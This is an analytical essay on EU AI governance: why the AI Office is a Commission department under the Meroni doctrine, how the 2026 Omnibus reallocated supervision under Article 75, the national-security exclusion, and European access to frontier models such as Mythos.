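In the 1950s the High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, ran a scheme that spread the cost of expensive imported scrap among steelmakers. Two bodies set up under private law handled its daily running. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court annulled it (case 9/56). In the passage Patrin (2021) quotes as central, the Court allowed an institution to delegate "clearly defined executive powers", which judges can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion that could amount to making economic policy. Delegating such discretion would replace the institution's choices with somebody else's and cause "an actual transfer of responsibility". The High Authority had a representative with a veto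 on the boards of the two bodies, but this was not enough to make the delegation lawful.

In *Romano*, a 1981 social security case, the Court of Justice added that a body without a basis in the treaty could not adopt acts with the force of law. Simoncini (2025) argues in *Eroding Meroni* that practice and later case law have steadily weakened these limits.

EU lawmakers may use the internal market power to set up a body that helps the states apply common rules uniformly, provided that its tasks are closely linked to those rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 2 May 2006* (2006), when it rejected the United Kingdom's challenge to the EU's network security agency, ENISA (C-217/04). The United Kingdom had argued that a measure harmonises national laws only if the states could have achieved the same result by all passing identical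 legislation, which cannot create an EU agency. The Court also accepted that national practice was likely to diverge because the technology was complex and changing fast, which is at least as true of AI. But ENISA only gave advice, so the judgment did not settle whether an agency could give orders.

In the short-selling case (C-270/12), the United Kingdom challenged the power of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The EU gave ESMA this power after the financial crisis. The United Kingdom objected that it gave the agency political discretion and went beyond the internal market power. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, agreed with the objection about the internal market power and recommended annulment, according to the Court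 of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013). European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) quotes the Advocate General's concern that agencies could become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) upheld the power because lawmakers had limited it. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to weigh the side effects, consult the EU's systemic risk board and review each measure at least every three months. The Court also held that a law based on Article 114 can let an agency address decisions to individual companies. An agency may therefore bind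 companies if the law defines its powers precisely and courts can review how it uses them.

### The independent office the Parliament wanted

The Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). That position would have replaced the Commission's proposed AI Board with an AI Office in Brussels, an independent EU body with legal personality. PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook* described an earlier draft by the Parliament's two lead negotiators as "a little short of a new EU agency".

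The Commission would have had little control over the AI Office proposed in the text adopted by the European Parliament. Each state's supervisory authority would have had one vote on the management board, while the Commission would have had a seat but no vote. The board would have set the budget and appointed the executive director, who could not take instructions from any government or other body. The Office would have answered to the Parliament and the Council.

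Despite its status, the proposed office could not have ordered a company to do anything. It would have monitored foundation models, advised authorities, coordinated their joint investigations and mediated when they disagreed. It would also have issued guidelines on what counts as a large training run, kept a record of such runs and published a yearly report.

*Meroni* was therefore no obstacle to the Office that the Parliament proposed. Nearly everything on the list resembles what ENISA was already doing in 2006, and non-binding mediation transfers no responsibility. The legal problem arose only with Spain's enforcement plan of November 2023, which included new powers over developers and gave them to the Commission from the start.

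### The decision of January 2024

The Commission created the present AI Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political deal and before the Act had been adopted. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, and subject to its annual management plan. The Office's officials came from DG CONNECT's existing staff. The Office can investigate and run evaluations, but its role in binding measures is to help prepare the Commission's decisions.

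According to the decision, the Commission set up the Office mainly because the EU needed its own expertise on AI and preparations for the Act were urgent. The decision does not mention limits on delegation, but this omission shows little about why the Office is not an agency. The Commission can arrange its own departments but cannot create a regulatory agency, which takes a law passed by the Parliament and the Council.

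The Parliament and the Council could have chosen differently in the final Act, but they kept the Commission's arrangement. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop EU expertise in AI through the Office. The Office is defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the Act's implementation and supervision. It therefore has no separate legal existence. A company that objects to a fine sues the Commission, and the Commission could reorganise the Office by amending its own decision.

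*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) calls the Office a "quasi-agency" because it seems to have some operational discretion without formal independence. The label fits the Office's daily work better than its powers, since it has only as much discretion as the commissioners allow.

Making the AI Office a Commission department avoids the *Meroni* limits on delegation, because no power leaves the institution. A department was therefore the safest choice in law, though not necessarily the only lawful one.

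### What an agency could lawfully have done

An agency could have done most of the AI Office's work, such as requesting documents, testing models, handling complaints and receiving incident reports, because these are technical tasks that lead up to a decision. It is less clear whether an agency could have designated advanced models, fined developers or taken models off the market.

Designation is the easiest of these to defend. The computing threshold is mechanical. For models below it, the Act lists criteria such as model size, benchmark results and number of business users. Applying them takes expert judgment, but a court can check the result against the list, which is close to what the Court accepted for ESMA. An agency could not have changed the threshold itself, because that takes a delegated act, and Article 290 TFEU allows lawmakers to delegate the power to amend parts of a law only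 to the Commission. But an agency could have prepared the new figure for the Commission to adopt, as the EU's financial agencies already do with technical standards.

An EU agency can also be given the power to impose fines. ESMA has supervised credit rating agencies since 2011, and it can fine them or withdraw the registration they need to operate. The law behind those fines lists individual infringements and sets amounts for them, whereas the AI Act sets a maximum and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Lawmakers would probably have had to write a tighter scale of fines for an agency, which is more a drafting problem than a constitutional one.

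The power to withdraw a model from the market would have been the hardest to give an agency under the *Meroni* doctrine. Thousands of businesses may depend on a model, so the decision involves weighing an uncertain risk of catastrophe against a certain economic loss, which looks very much like the policy choice that *Meroni* reserves for the institutions. Lawmakers could have narrowed the power as they did for short selling, with defined triggers, mandatory consultation and an expiry date. A power to suspend a model for three months while tests continue might well have survived a legal challenge, but an open-ended power to remove one probably would not have.

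Banking offers a way round this. When a bank fails, an agency called the Single Resolution Board draws up the rescue or winding-up scheme. Under the rule quoted by lagen.nu, the Commission then has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its "discretionary aspects". In June 2017 the Board arranged the sale of Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to Santander for one euro, and the Commission approved it less than an hour later. Investors argued that the Commission had rubber-stamped the agency's decision. The General Court rejected their claims in 2022. On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the discretionary and technical aspects of such a scheme are "inextricably linked", so investors must challenge the Commission's endorsement rather than the Board's scheme. Simoncini reads this as a significant limit on what the agency can decide alone.

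The Court of Justice of the European Union has since given the Single Resolution Board more discretion. *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board*, decided on 11 December 2025, concerned a decision not to adopt a resolution scheme. The Board welcomed the ruling as confirmation that it can leave a failing bank out of resolution without another institution's approval.

If the EU had copied its arrangement for failing banks, an AI agency would have tested a model and drafted the withdrawal order, and the Commission would have decided. Commissioners cannot quickly repeat a biological-weapons evaluation, so they might approve the agency's draft without checking it properly, which is what the Banco Popular investors complained the Commission had done in their case. The same risk exists with the AI Office, because Commissioners depend on its evaluations too.

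Novelli and colleagues compared a Commission department, a separate agency and a combination of the two. They judged the combination the most robust because it balanced the strengths and weaknesses of the others. They also considered turning the Office into a service shared by all the EU institutions, like the EU's computer emergency team, but such services mostly provide support and do not enforce rules against companies.

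### Two other supervisors

The European Central Bank (ECB), which has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, is a poor precedent for a strong, independent AI supervisor. The ECB is an institution named in the treaties, which guarantee its independence, and Article 127(6) TFEU specifically allows the Council to give it tasks in banking supervision, so *Meroni* hardly matters there. No treaty article does the same for an AI supervisor, and adding one would need the agreement of all 27 member states.

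The Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt is a much closer comparison. It is an agency, it rests on Article 114 like most of the AI Act, and from 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms, with the power to fine them. The Parliament and the Council adopted its founding regulation in May 2024, the same month the Council gave the AI Act its final approval, so lawmakers at the time evidently did not think *Meroni* ruled out an agency with direct powers over companies.

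The same example suggests that time is a better explanation for the AI Office. The Commission proposed the anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, so more than six years will pass between the proposal and the first direct supervision. The duties on general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, about 20 months after the deal on the AI Act. The Commission could staff a department in that time, and it was already enforcing the Digital Services Act against large platforms. Lawmakers could still have started with a department and moved the work to an agency later, but the Act contains no such plan, and the 2026 Omnibus gave the Office more to do without changing its status.

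### Independence from trade and industry

The main objection to the arrangement is that the Commission does more than enforce the AI Act. It also promotes European industry and negotiates trade deals, including with the United States, where most leading developers are based and whose government has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules. Under the January 2024 decision, the Office itself must support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, so the staff who investigate developers work in an organisation that also promotes the use of AI.

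In early September 2025, for example, press reports said that the Commission had held back a planned competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns about relations with Washington. A few days later it fined Google €2.95 billion anyway. The pressure evidently delayed the decision, although it does not seem to have changed the outcome.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that the Commission answers to an elected Parliament and can bind companies directly. Parliament does hold the Commission to account. In 2026, for example, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had to reply with staff figures (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But Parliament's strongest sanction is to dismiss the whole Commission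 by a two-thirds vote, which is far too severe for a dispute over one model. The independent office proposed in 2023 would also have answered to Parliament, so this accountability is not unique to a Commission department.

ESMA can also bind companies, but a developer fined by an agency could add *Meroni* to its grounds of appeal. Investors in Banco Popular litigated for years over the division of roles between the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, and the Commission. A developer fined by the Commission has no such argument, which is a considerable advantage for a new regulator facing very rich companies.

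The two designs offer similar legal protection from outside instructions. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments or other bodies, in much the same words that the Parliament proposed for its executive director, though the director would not have taken instructions from commissioners either. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, but it has no matching rule to protect the Office's investigators from the commissioners above them.

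An agency would have had its own weaknesses. National authorities would have controlled the agency the Parliament proposed, and some of them answer to governments with domestic AI companies to protect. The anti-money-laundering authority reduces this problem by leaving decisions on individual firms mainly to a small board of full-time members. An agency also could not have stopped legislators from changing the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, and a year later the Parliament and the Council delayed the high-risk rules.

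An independent agency would have helped most in cases the Commission chooses not to investigate. If the Commission fines a developer for a bad reason, the Court can annul the fine. But when it decides not to open an investigation during a trade negotiation, the developer's rivals and the public have no decision to challenge, and usually nobody outside the Commission will know.

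## The line between models and systems, redrawn in 2026

Because the AI Act has separate supervisors for models and AI systems, a company that trains a model and builds a chatbot on it could answer to the AI Office for the model and to a national authority for the chatbot, even if the same fault affects both. Article 75 of the Act deals with this problem, and the AI Omnibus rewrote it before it applied.

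### What Article 75 left open in 2024

The original wording, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, covered systems based on a general-purpose model where the same provider had developed both. For these systems, the AI Office would "have powers to monitor and supervise compliance", including all the powers of a market surveillance authority. The aim, according to Recital 161 (reproduced by Springlex), was to avoid overlapping competences.

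The article would not have prevented overlapping claims. It gave the AI Office powers without removing anyone else's, unlike Article 88, which makes the Office's role exclusive for models. Article 74 assigns regulated products, banks' systems and police systems to specialised national supervisors, and it made no exception for providers that had also developed the model. If a bank had trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring tool on it, both the AI Office and the financial supervisor could have claimed authority over the tool.

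The word "provider" also caused difficulty. It means a single person or legal entity, but in a large technology group one subsidiary may train the models while another sells the products. Read literally, the 2024 text would have left national authorities to oversee such a group's chatbot.

It was also unclear whether the AI Office could fine anyone over a system. The Act let the Commission fine model providers but left the rules on most other penalties to the member states.

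Nobody had to resolve these questions in practice, because the Omnibus replaced the first paragraph of Article 75 six days before the article was due to apply, on 2 August 2026.

### From the Commission's proposal to the final text

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the AI Office "exclusively competent" for AI systems built on their provider's own model, except in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI Office would also oversee AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, whoever had made the underlying model.

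The Commission also wanted to define the AI Office's enforcement powers over these systems, including fines, in its own implementing act. By the time Dutch senators objected in March 2026, the Council was already moving those powers into the law itself.

The governments in the Council accepted the transfer but reduced it. After Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, issued the first compromise text, Stieffatre reported in *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* that the 27 were generally uneasy about the Commission's approach. That unease concerned the whole Omnibus, but later drafts show its effect on supervision. The second compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 12 February, left critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply to national authorities. It also put provisions on the AI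 Office's investigations, including judicial authorisation, into the law.

The third compromise extended the exceptions further, to police, border and judicial authorities and to financial institutions, according to an explanatory note of 6 March, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). Whenever the AI Office needed access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority would have to help. The Commission had proposed to run the pre-sale checks on some high-risk systems itself, with the option of using independent assessment bodies, but the Council made their use compulsory.

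The note's only explanation for the exceptions is that they make the boundary clearer. Recital 31 of the final law justifies them by saying that national authorities should keep their role where a sector already has its own supervisor. This reason suits banking, where the supervisor already knows the bank, its customers and its other software. For the police, the stronger reason is probably that the Act requires their supervisor to be independent, and the AI Office is part of the Commission.

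The Parliament wanted much the same as the Council. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that both drafts extended the AI Office's role to systems and models from the same corporate group and added exceptions for national authorities. The Parliament's draft also introduced a duty to give the AI Office adequate resources. A comparison of the three positions published by Mondaq found that all the institutions agreed on centralising oversight where the model and the system have the same provider. The governments' resistance was therefore about the exceptions and safeguards rather than centralisation itself.

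The Council's negotiating mandate dates from 13 March and the Parliament's position from 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The two sides failed to agree in April but reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) lists the Council's additions, which cover police, border and judicial authorities and financial institutions, among the exceptions in that deal.

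The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, and 174 members, more than a quarter of those taking part, abstained (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The vote covered the whole Omnibus, including the delay to the high-risk rules, so the abstentions are weak evidence of members' views on Article 75. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

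### Berlin and the data protection authorities

One regional government, Berlin's, argued openly for the transfer. *Brüsseler Zentralisierungskurs bei der KI-Regulierung* (2026) contains its answers to written questions from Bronson, a member of the state parliament for the far-right AfD. Bronson called the proposal a loss of sovereignty and asked whether Berlin's own supervisors would lose importance.

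Berlin's state government welcomed the transfer in its reply of 30 March, saying the AI Office could pool specialised expertise that would otherwise be spread over 27 national authorities. It also expected stronger enforcement against the largest platforms and search engines, because the Commission already applies the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act to large technology companies. Berlin said, for example, that the effects of recommendation algorithms on a platform are easier to judge at European level. It added that uniform supervision would spare the city's start-ups from differing interpretations of the rules.

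These are reasonable arguments for the platform rule, but they are weaker for the rest of the proposal, because Berlin partly misdescribed it. Berlin said in its reply that the AI Office would gain the main enforcement power over models with systemic risk, while national authorities kept "smaller" AI applications. But the Commission already had that power under the 2024 Act. The Omnibus divides oversight of systems mostly by who made the underlying model, so the AI Office can also oversee small applications.

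The EU's data protection authorities were more cautious. In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the general aim of the Omnibus but opposed several of its changes to companies' duties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. They also backed an EU-level sandbox for testing new AI systems under supervision, on condition that data protection authorities took part, and the final law includes them. The Council's exceptions also partly addressed their concern, which Dutch senators had cited, that national supervisors would lose powers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that the Council's position reflected some of the concerns in the opinion.

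### The rule since August 2026

Under the final text of Article 75(1), in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking. EU competition law uses "undertaking" for a business as an economic unit, which usually includes a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. National authorities keep four groups of these systems:

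- systems related to products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, lifts and machinery;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water, gas and electricity;
- systems "provided by" police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers the provider, and covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. A hospital or employer that buys the product therefore still answers to its national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor keeps its role for systems that EU bodies use, although this appears only in a recital.

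When a model's developer sells its own software for hiring, grading exams or deciding on welfare benefits, the AI Office now supervises that software instead of national authorities. The exception for justice does not cover elections, although the Act puts both in the same point of its high-risk list. The AI Office would therefore supervise a developer's own tool for influencing how people vote, while an independent national authority would still supervise a similar tool that another firm built on the same model.

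The rule on platforms remained a separate point of Article 75(1) after the negotiations. It covers AI systems that are themselves very large online platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act, or that are integrated into one. It applies regardless of who made the underlying model, and none of the four exceptions limits it.

Microsoft's Copilot shows how these rules could divide supervision of one product. Bing is a very large online search engine, so the AI Office supervises Copilot in Bing. When Copilot runs in Word on a model from OpenAI, the supervisor is probably a national authority, because Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI but does not appear to control it. If Microsoft switched Copilot in Word to a model of its own, the AI Office would take over. Article 75 has no rule for a system that uses both its provider's own model and another company's, an increasingly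 common design.

Under recital 32, the AI Office and the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This limit protects companies' rights of defence, but a company suspected of breaching one law could stop the Commission from using documents gathered under the other, even if they point to the breach.

### One model in four products

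Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model. It runs its own chatbot on the model and licenses the model to other firms, which build a credit-scoring tool, a medical device and a police tool. The AI Office supervises the model in all four cases, but who supervises each product depends on who made it.

| Product | If another firm makes it (2024 and 2026 texts) | If the model's developer makes it, 2024 text | If the model's developer makes it, 2026 text |
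|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | National market surveillance authority | AI Office, perhaps alongside a national authority | AI Office alone |
| Credit-scoring tool | Financial supervisor if a bank provides it, otherwise another national authority | AI Office, perhaps alongside a national authority | AI Office, unless the developer is a regulated financial institution |
| Medical device | National authority for medical devices | AI Office and the device authority could both claim it | Device authority alone |
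| Police tool | Data protection authority or an equally independent body | AI Office and that body could both claim it | Disputed: AI Office on a literal reading |

The 2026 text settles who supervises the company's own chatbot, but not who supervises every use of it. Suppose an Austrian employer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants. Because that is a high-risk purpose, the employer may become the provider of a new high-risk system, which the Austrian authority would then supervise. The chatbot's maker must normally help the new provider with documents and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, however, it owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers have good reason to put that in their terms of use. If they do, the Austrian authority would be investigating an employer that doesn't have the documents, and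 would have to ask the AI Office for them.

The Omnibus also changed where reports of serious incidents go. If the American company sells its own hiring tool, it will have to report any serious incident to the AI Office once the high-risk rules apply. The AI Office must pass this information to the authority in the state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Dublin and the harm occurred in Vienna, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. It would have to contact the Austrian authority only before a decision to restrict or withdraw the tool in Austria.

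If a German bank builds its credit-scoring tool on the licensed model, the financial supervisor oversees the tool under both texts and can examine the bank's data, tests and records. It cannot demand the same from the American company. The bank and the company must agree in writing what information and technical access the bank needs to comply with the Act, and the Omnibus introduced fines for ignoring this duty. But the agreement is a contract between two businesses, and the company may want to reveal as little as possible. If the model's training causes an unfair score, the supervisor depends on the information that the bank obtained or that the AI Office considers relevant.

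The device authority supervises the medical device, and since the Omnibus this is true even if the American company that makes the model also makes the device. The 2026 text is clearer on this point than the old one, and it keeps inspectors who understand hospitals. The risk is that each authority sees too little to connect related failures, rather than the overlapping supervision that Recital 4 of the Omnibus urges the Commission and the national authorities to avoid. If the model gives wrong drug doses, a device authority in Portugal may see an injured patient while the AI Office sees complaints about the chatbot. Reporting of injuries from medical devices falls mainly under medical device law, which doesn't direct reports to the AI Office.

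If an independent software firm builds the police tool, the data protection authority or an equivalent body supervises it under both texts. The 2026 text is harder to apply if the American company sells its own tool to the police, because the exception covers systems "provided by" police forces and here the provider is the company. On a literal reading, the AI Office supervises the company, and the independent national body supervises only the police force that uses the tool.

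Several summaries read the exception more broadly. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes it in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as covering systems that police and border authorities use, as does the CADE Project, a civil-society alliance, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). There is a good argument for this reading. Article 75 applies only where the model and the system come from the same provider or group, and police forces hardly ever train general-purpose models. If "provided by" has its ordinary legal meaning, the exception therefore protects almost nothing, and EU courts usually avoid readings that leave a rule without effect.

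The text also supports the literal reading. For courts and critical infrastructure, the same list defines the exception by the system's purpose, whoever provides it, so the lawmakers knew how to write the wider version. Article 75 provides for cases where the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, which suggests that they expected it to supervise some systems held by public authorities.

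The exception has another drafting flaw. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", a paragraph that deals only with financial institutions. The condition presumably applies only to those institutions, because otherwise the exception would cover no police systems.

The dispute matters because the two supervisors would see different evidence. The AI Office could inspect the company and test the tool, but it would need the national authority's help to reach police data. The national authority could see how officers used the tool and whom it flagged, but under the literal reading it would have no direct power over the company that built it. If it suspected the company of a breach, it would have to request action from the AI Office through its country's single point of contact. In a state that had not yet named one, there would be no one to send the request.

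## National security as a power the states kept

The AI Act assigns a supervisor to police tools, though which one is in doubt. It assigns none to a tool that an intelligence service uses solely for its own work, because the member states never gave the EU power over national security.

### What the treaty reserves

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the essential functions of the state, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. Under the same article, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaty does not define national security. In 2020 the Court of Justice described it as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country.

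Law and order is on the same list, but the treaties also give the EU shared power over police cooperation and criminal justice, so policing is not reserved to the states in the same way. Defence stays mostly with national governments, which also run a common EU defence policy, largely by unanimity. Even so, the Court held in 2021 (C-742/19) that EU limits on working time can apply to a soldier's routine guard duty, though not to military operations. Public safety is a broader concept than national security, and EU laws may pursue it, as the Firearms judgment showed. The Court regards threats to national security as more serious by nature than a general risk of disorder, even grave disorder.

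These distinctions depend on the threat, which makes them awkward to apply to a tool. A gang could use an AI model to encrypt a hospital's records for ransom, which is a crime, and a foreign state could use the same model to shut down the power grid, which threatens national security.

### La Quadrature du Net

In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and two joined cases), decided in October 2020, the Court rejected the argument that EU law stops applying wherever a government invokes national security. French law required telecoms and internet companies to keep data on when, where and with whom all their customers communicated, partly for the intelligence services. Several governments argued that the EU's privacy directive for electronic communications did not apply, since it excludes state security and Article 4(2) leaves that field to them.

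The Court held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because it protects national security. The directive applies if the state orders companies to store or hand over data, but not if the state's own services intercept communications without placing duties on companies.

National security still mattered a great deal when the Court then decided what the directive allowed. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present, or foreseeable, may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. The Court did not allow such blanket retention to fight crime.

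The AI Act also places its duties mainly on companies. After this judgment, governments could not rely on Article 4(2) alone to keep their security suppliers outside the Act, and they wanted an exclusion in its text.

### How national security got into Article 2(3)

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". That November, the Council compiled a table of written comments from 17 member states. The published version, with some passages withheld, shows at least nine asking to exclude national security too: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. France reported the Commission's view that national security was out of scope "by nature", but said that several institutions feared the Court would disagree unless the text said so.

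Sweden made the legal argument most fully, citing *La Quadrature du Net* and a British case decided the same day. It added that very few systems are developed exclusively for security or defence, so a test of exclusive purpose would exempt almost none. Czechia objected that the draft would exempt systems that a security agency built itself but not those it bought. Denmark wanted the exclusion to cover private contractors, and it wanted a guarantee that nobody would have to supply information if doing so went against national security interests.

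Malta objected to the exclusion itself and wanted the Act to cover even military systems, with exemptions only after a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment. Poland suggested wording that seems to end the military exemption once a system affects civilian life. Portugal proposed no change.

The Council's position of December 2022 went further than most of these requests. It excluded any system placed on the market or used for activities concerning military, defence or national security, regardless of the type of entity carrying them out, and dropped the word "exclusively". The Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's narrow military exclusion. That summer a coalition of civil-society groups, including the digital-rights network EDRi, urged negotiators to reject the Council's exemption, fearing it would free state surveillance from the Act's safeguards.

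The final Article 2(3) combines the two positions. It excludes national security from the Act, as the Council wanted, but only for systems placed on the market or used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes. It also provides that the Act does not affect the states' competences in national security, whichever entity they entrust with the work. This solved Czechia's problem, since an agency may now buy its tools without bringing them under the Act.

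Recital 24 covers AI systems sold for both civilian and national security purposes. A company that sells image-analysis software to airports and to an intelligence service must comply with the Act because one of the purposes is civilian, but the service may use the software without following the Act's rules for deployers. If the service later lends the ordinary police a tool built only for itself, the Act applies to the police's use.

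### What the AI Office may test

An advanced model can draft marketing emails in one product and look for flaws in an enemy's networks in another, so it almost never has an exclusively military or security purpose. In any case, the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems" and does not mention models. A provider therefore can't remove a model from the AI Office's oversight by also selling it to an army.

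A model trained for a single security service would be a harder case. The service would have to rely on the general sentence about the states' competences, which would probably be enough if the service belonged to a member state. A model made only for an American agency would be outside the Act because nobody would have placed it on the EU market.

The AI Office may also examine whether a commercial model can mount cyberattacks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public security, and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats misuse of models for cyberattacks as part of the supervision that began on 2 August. Although a government could object that offensive cyber capabilities are a matter of national security, the AI Office would be checking a company's product for dangers it brings to the market, and *La Quadrature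 du Net* suggests that EU law can impose duties on companies even where state security is at stake.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) points out that the definition of systemic risk concerns significant effects on the EU market and harms that spread at scale, not the exposure of any one state. If a model were very good at breaking one country's electronic identity cards, that government would have an urgent problem that might not count as systemic for the EU.

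The AI Office also has no right to see how an intelligence service uses a model, which flaws the service has found with it or what classified tests have revealed. Article 346 TFEU lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The Office can ask the provider instead, but Article 91 of the Act does not address cases where national secrecy law forbids the provider to answer.

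### The national institutes

Much of the relevant expertise is in bodies close to the security services. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has worked under the secretariat-general for defence and national security since its creation in 2009, according to the record of an Assemblée nationale hearing. ANSSI is one of four existing organisations behind France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), launched in 2025 without its own legal entity. According to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*, INESIA's scope is narrower than that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release.

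Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute, DE-AISI. It started as a virtual body in Berlin, drawing on the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that also enforces the AI Act in Germany. Pralle and colleagues think the institute should look beyond the general-purpose models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. For example, a specialised model trained on genomes could help someone design a pathogen without being general-purpose.

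The institute has no regulatory powers, and Pralle and colleagues want a clear line between it and the bodies that do. Developers give such institutes access voluntarily and may hold back if they fear that the Bundesnetzagentur will learn of a weakness and ask the Commission to act on it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should perhaps pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer.

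In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), Wählisch, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, worries that Britain's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous capability but cannot make a company fix it, and that it may lose future access if it criticises a company too strongly. He therefore wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction and when the AI Office must become involved.

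The two concerns conflict less than they seem to, at least for advanced models, because the AI Office can test those on its own initiative. A general warning from the institute that recent models have become much better at some kind of attack might be enough for the Office to run its own tests, and the institute would not have to hand over anyone's confidential data.

Cooperation has so far been informal. Germany's digital ministry reportedly said in August that exchanges with the AI Office and with partners in France and Britain had begun. The European Commission plans an EU evaluation capacity for 2027, which will draw partly on member states' know-how. It also plans a working group on the use of frontier AI in defence with the member states, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Defence Agency. Until the new capacity exists, the AI Office has to rely largely on outside evaluators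 and on its own safety unit, which has just over 40 staff, many of them cybersecurity specialists (Agence Europe). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The Act does not oblige those organisations to share their findings.

### Getting access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could outperform people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected organisations. heise online's *Anthropic*, citing Politico, listed these as 12 technology companies and about 40 others, with US government agencies reportedly also involved. Of eight European cybersecurity authorities that Politico asked, only Germany's BSI had been in contact with Anthropic. The BSI's president said developers had explained how the model worked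 but the agency had not been able to test it (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026).

The Commission could not yet compel access to Mythos. A spokesperson said it would ensure access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But those powers are for supervising providers. They do not entitle ENISA or a national agency to use the model to find flaws in Europe's hospitals and power grids before attackers do, which was what the defenders wanted.

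That kind of access required an agreement. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, and they discussed how to make it secure (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides reached a deal in early June. Within days, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, overrode the EU's agreement with an export-control directive. Anthropic said the directive required it to cut off all non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and a less powerful public model (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*).

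In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The agency already had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, and it received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, whereas Mythos had taken five months (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The enforcement powers that had begun a month earlier may partly explain OpenAI's quicker response, but OpenAI had already been more forthcoming in the spring.

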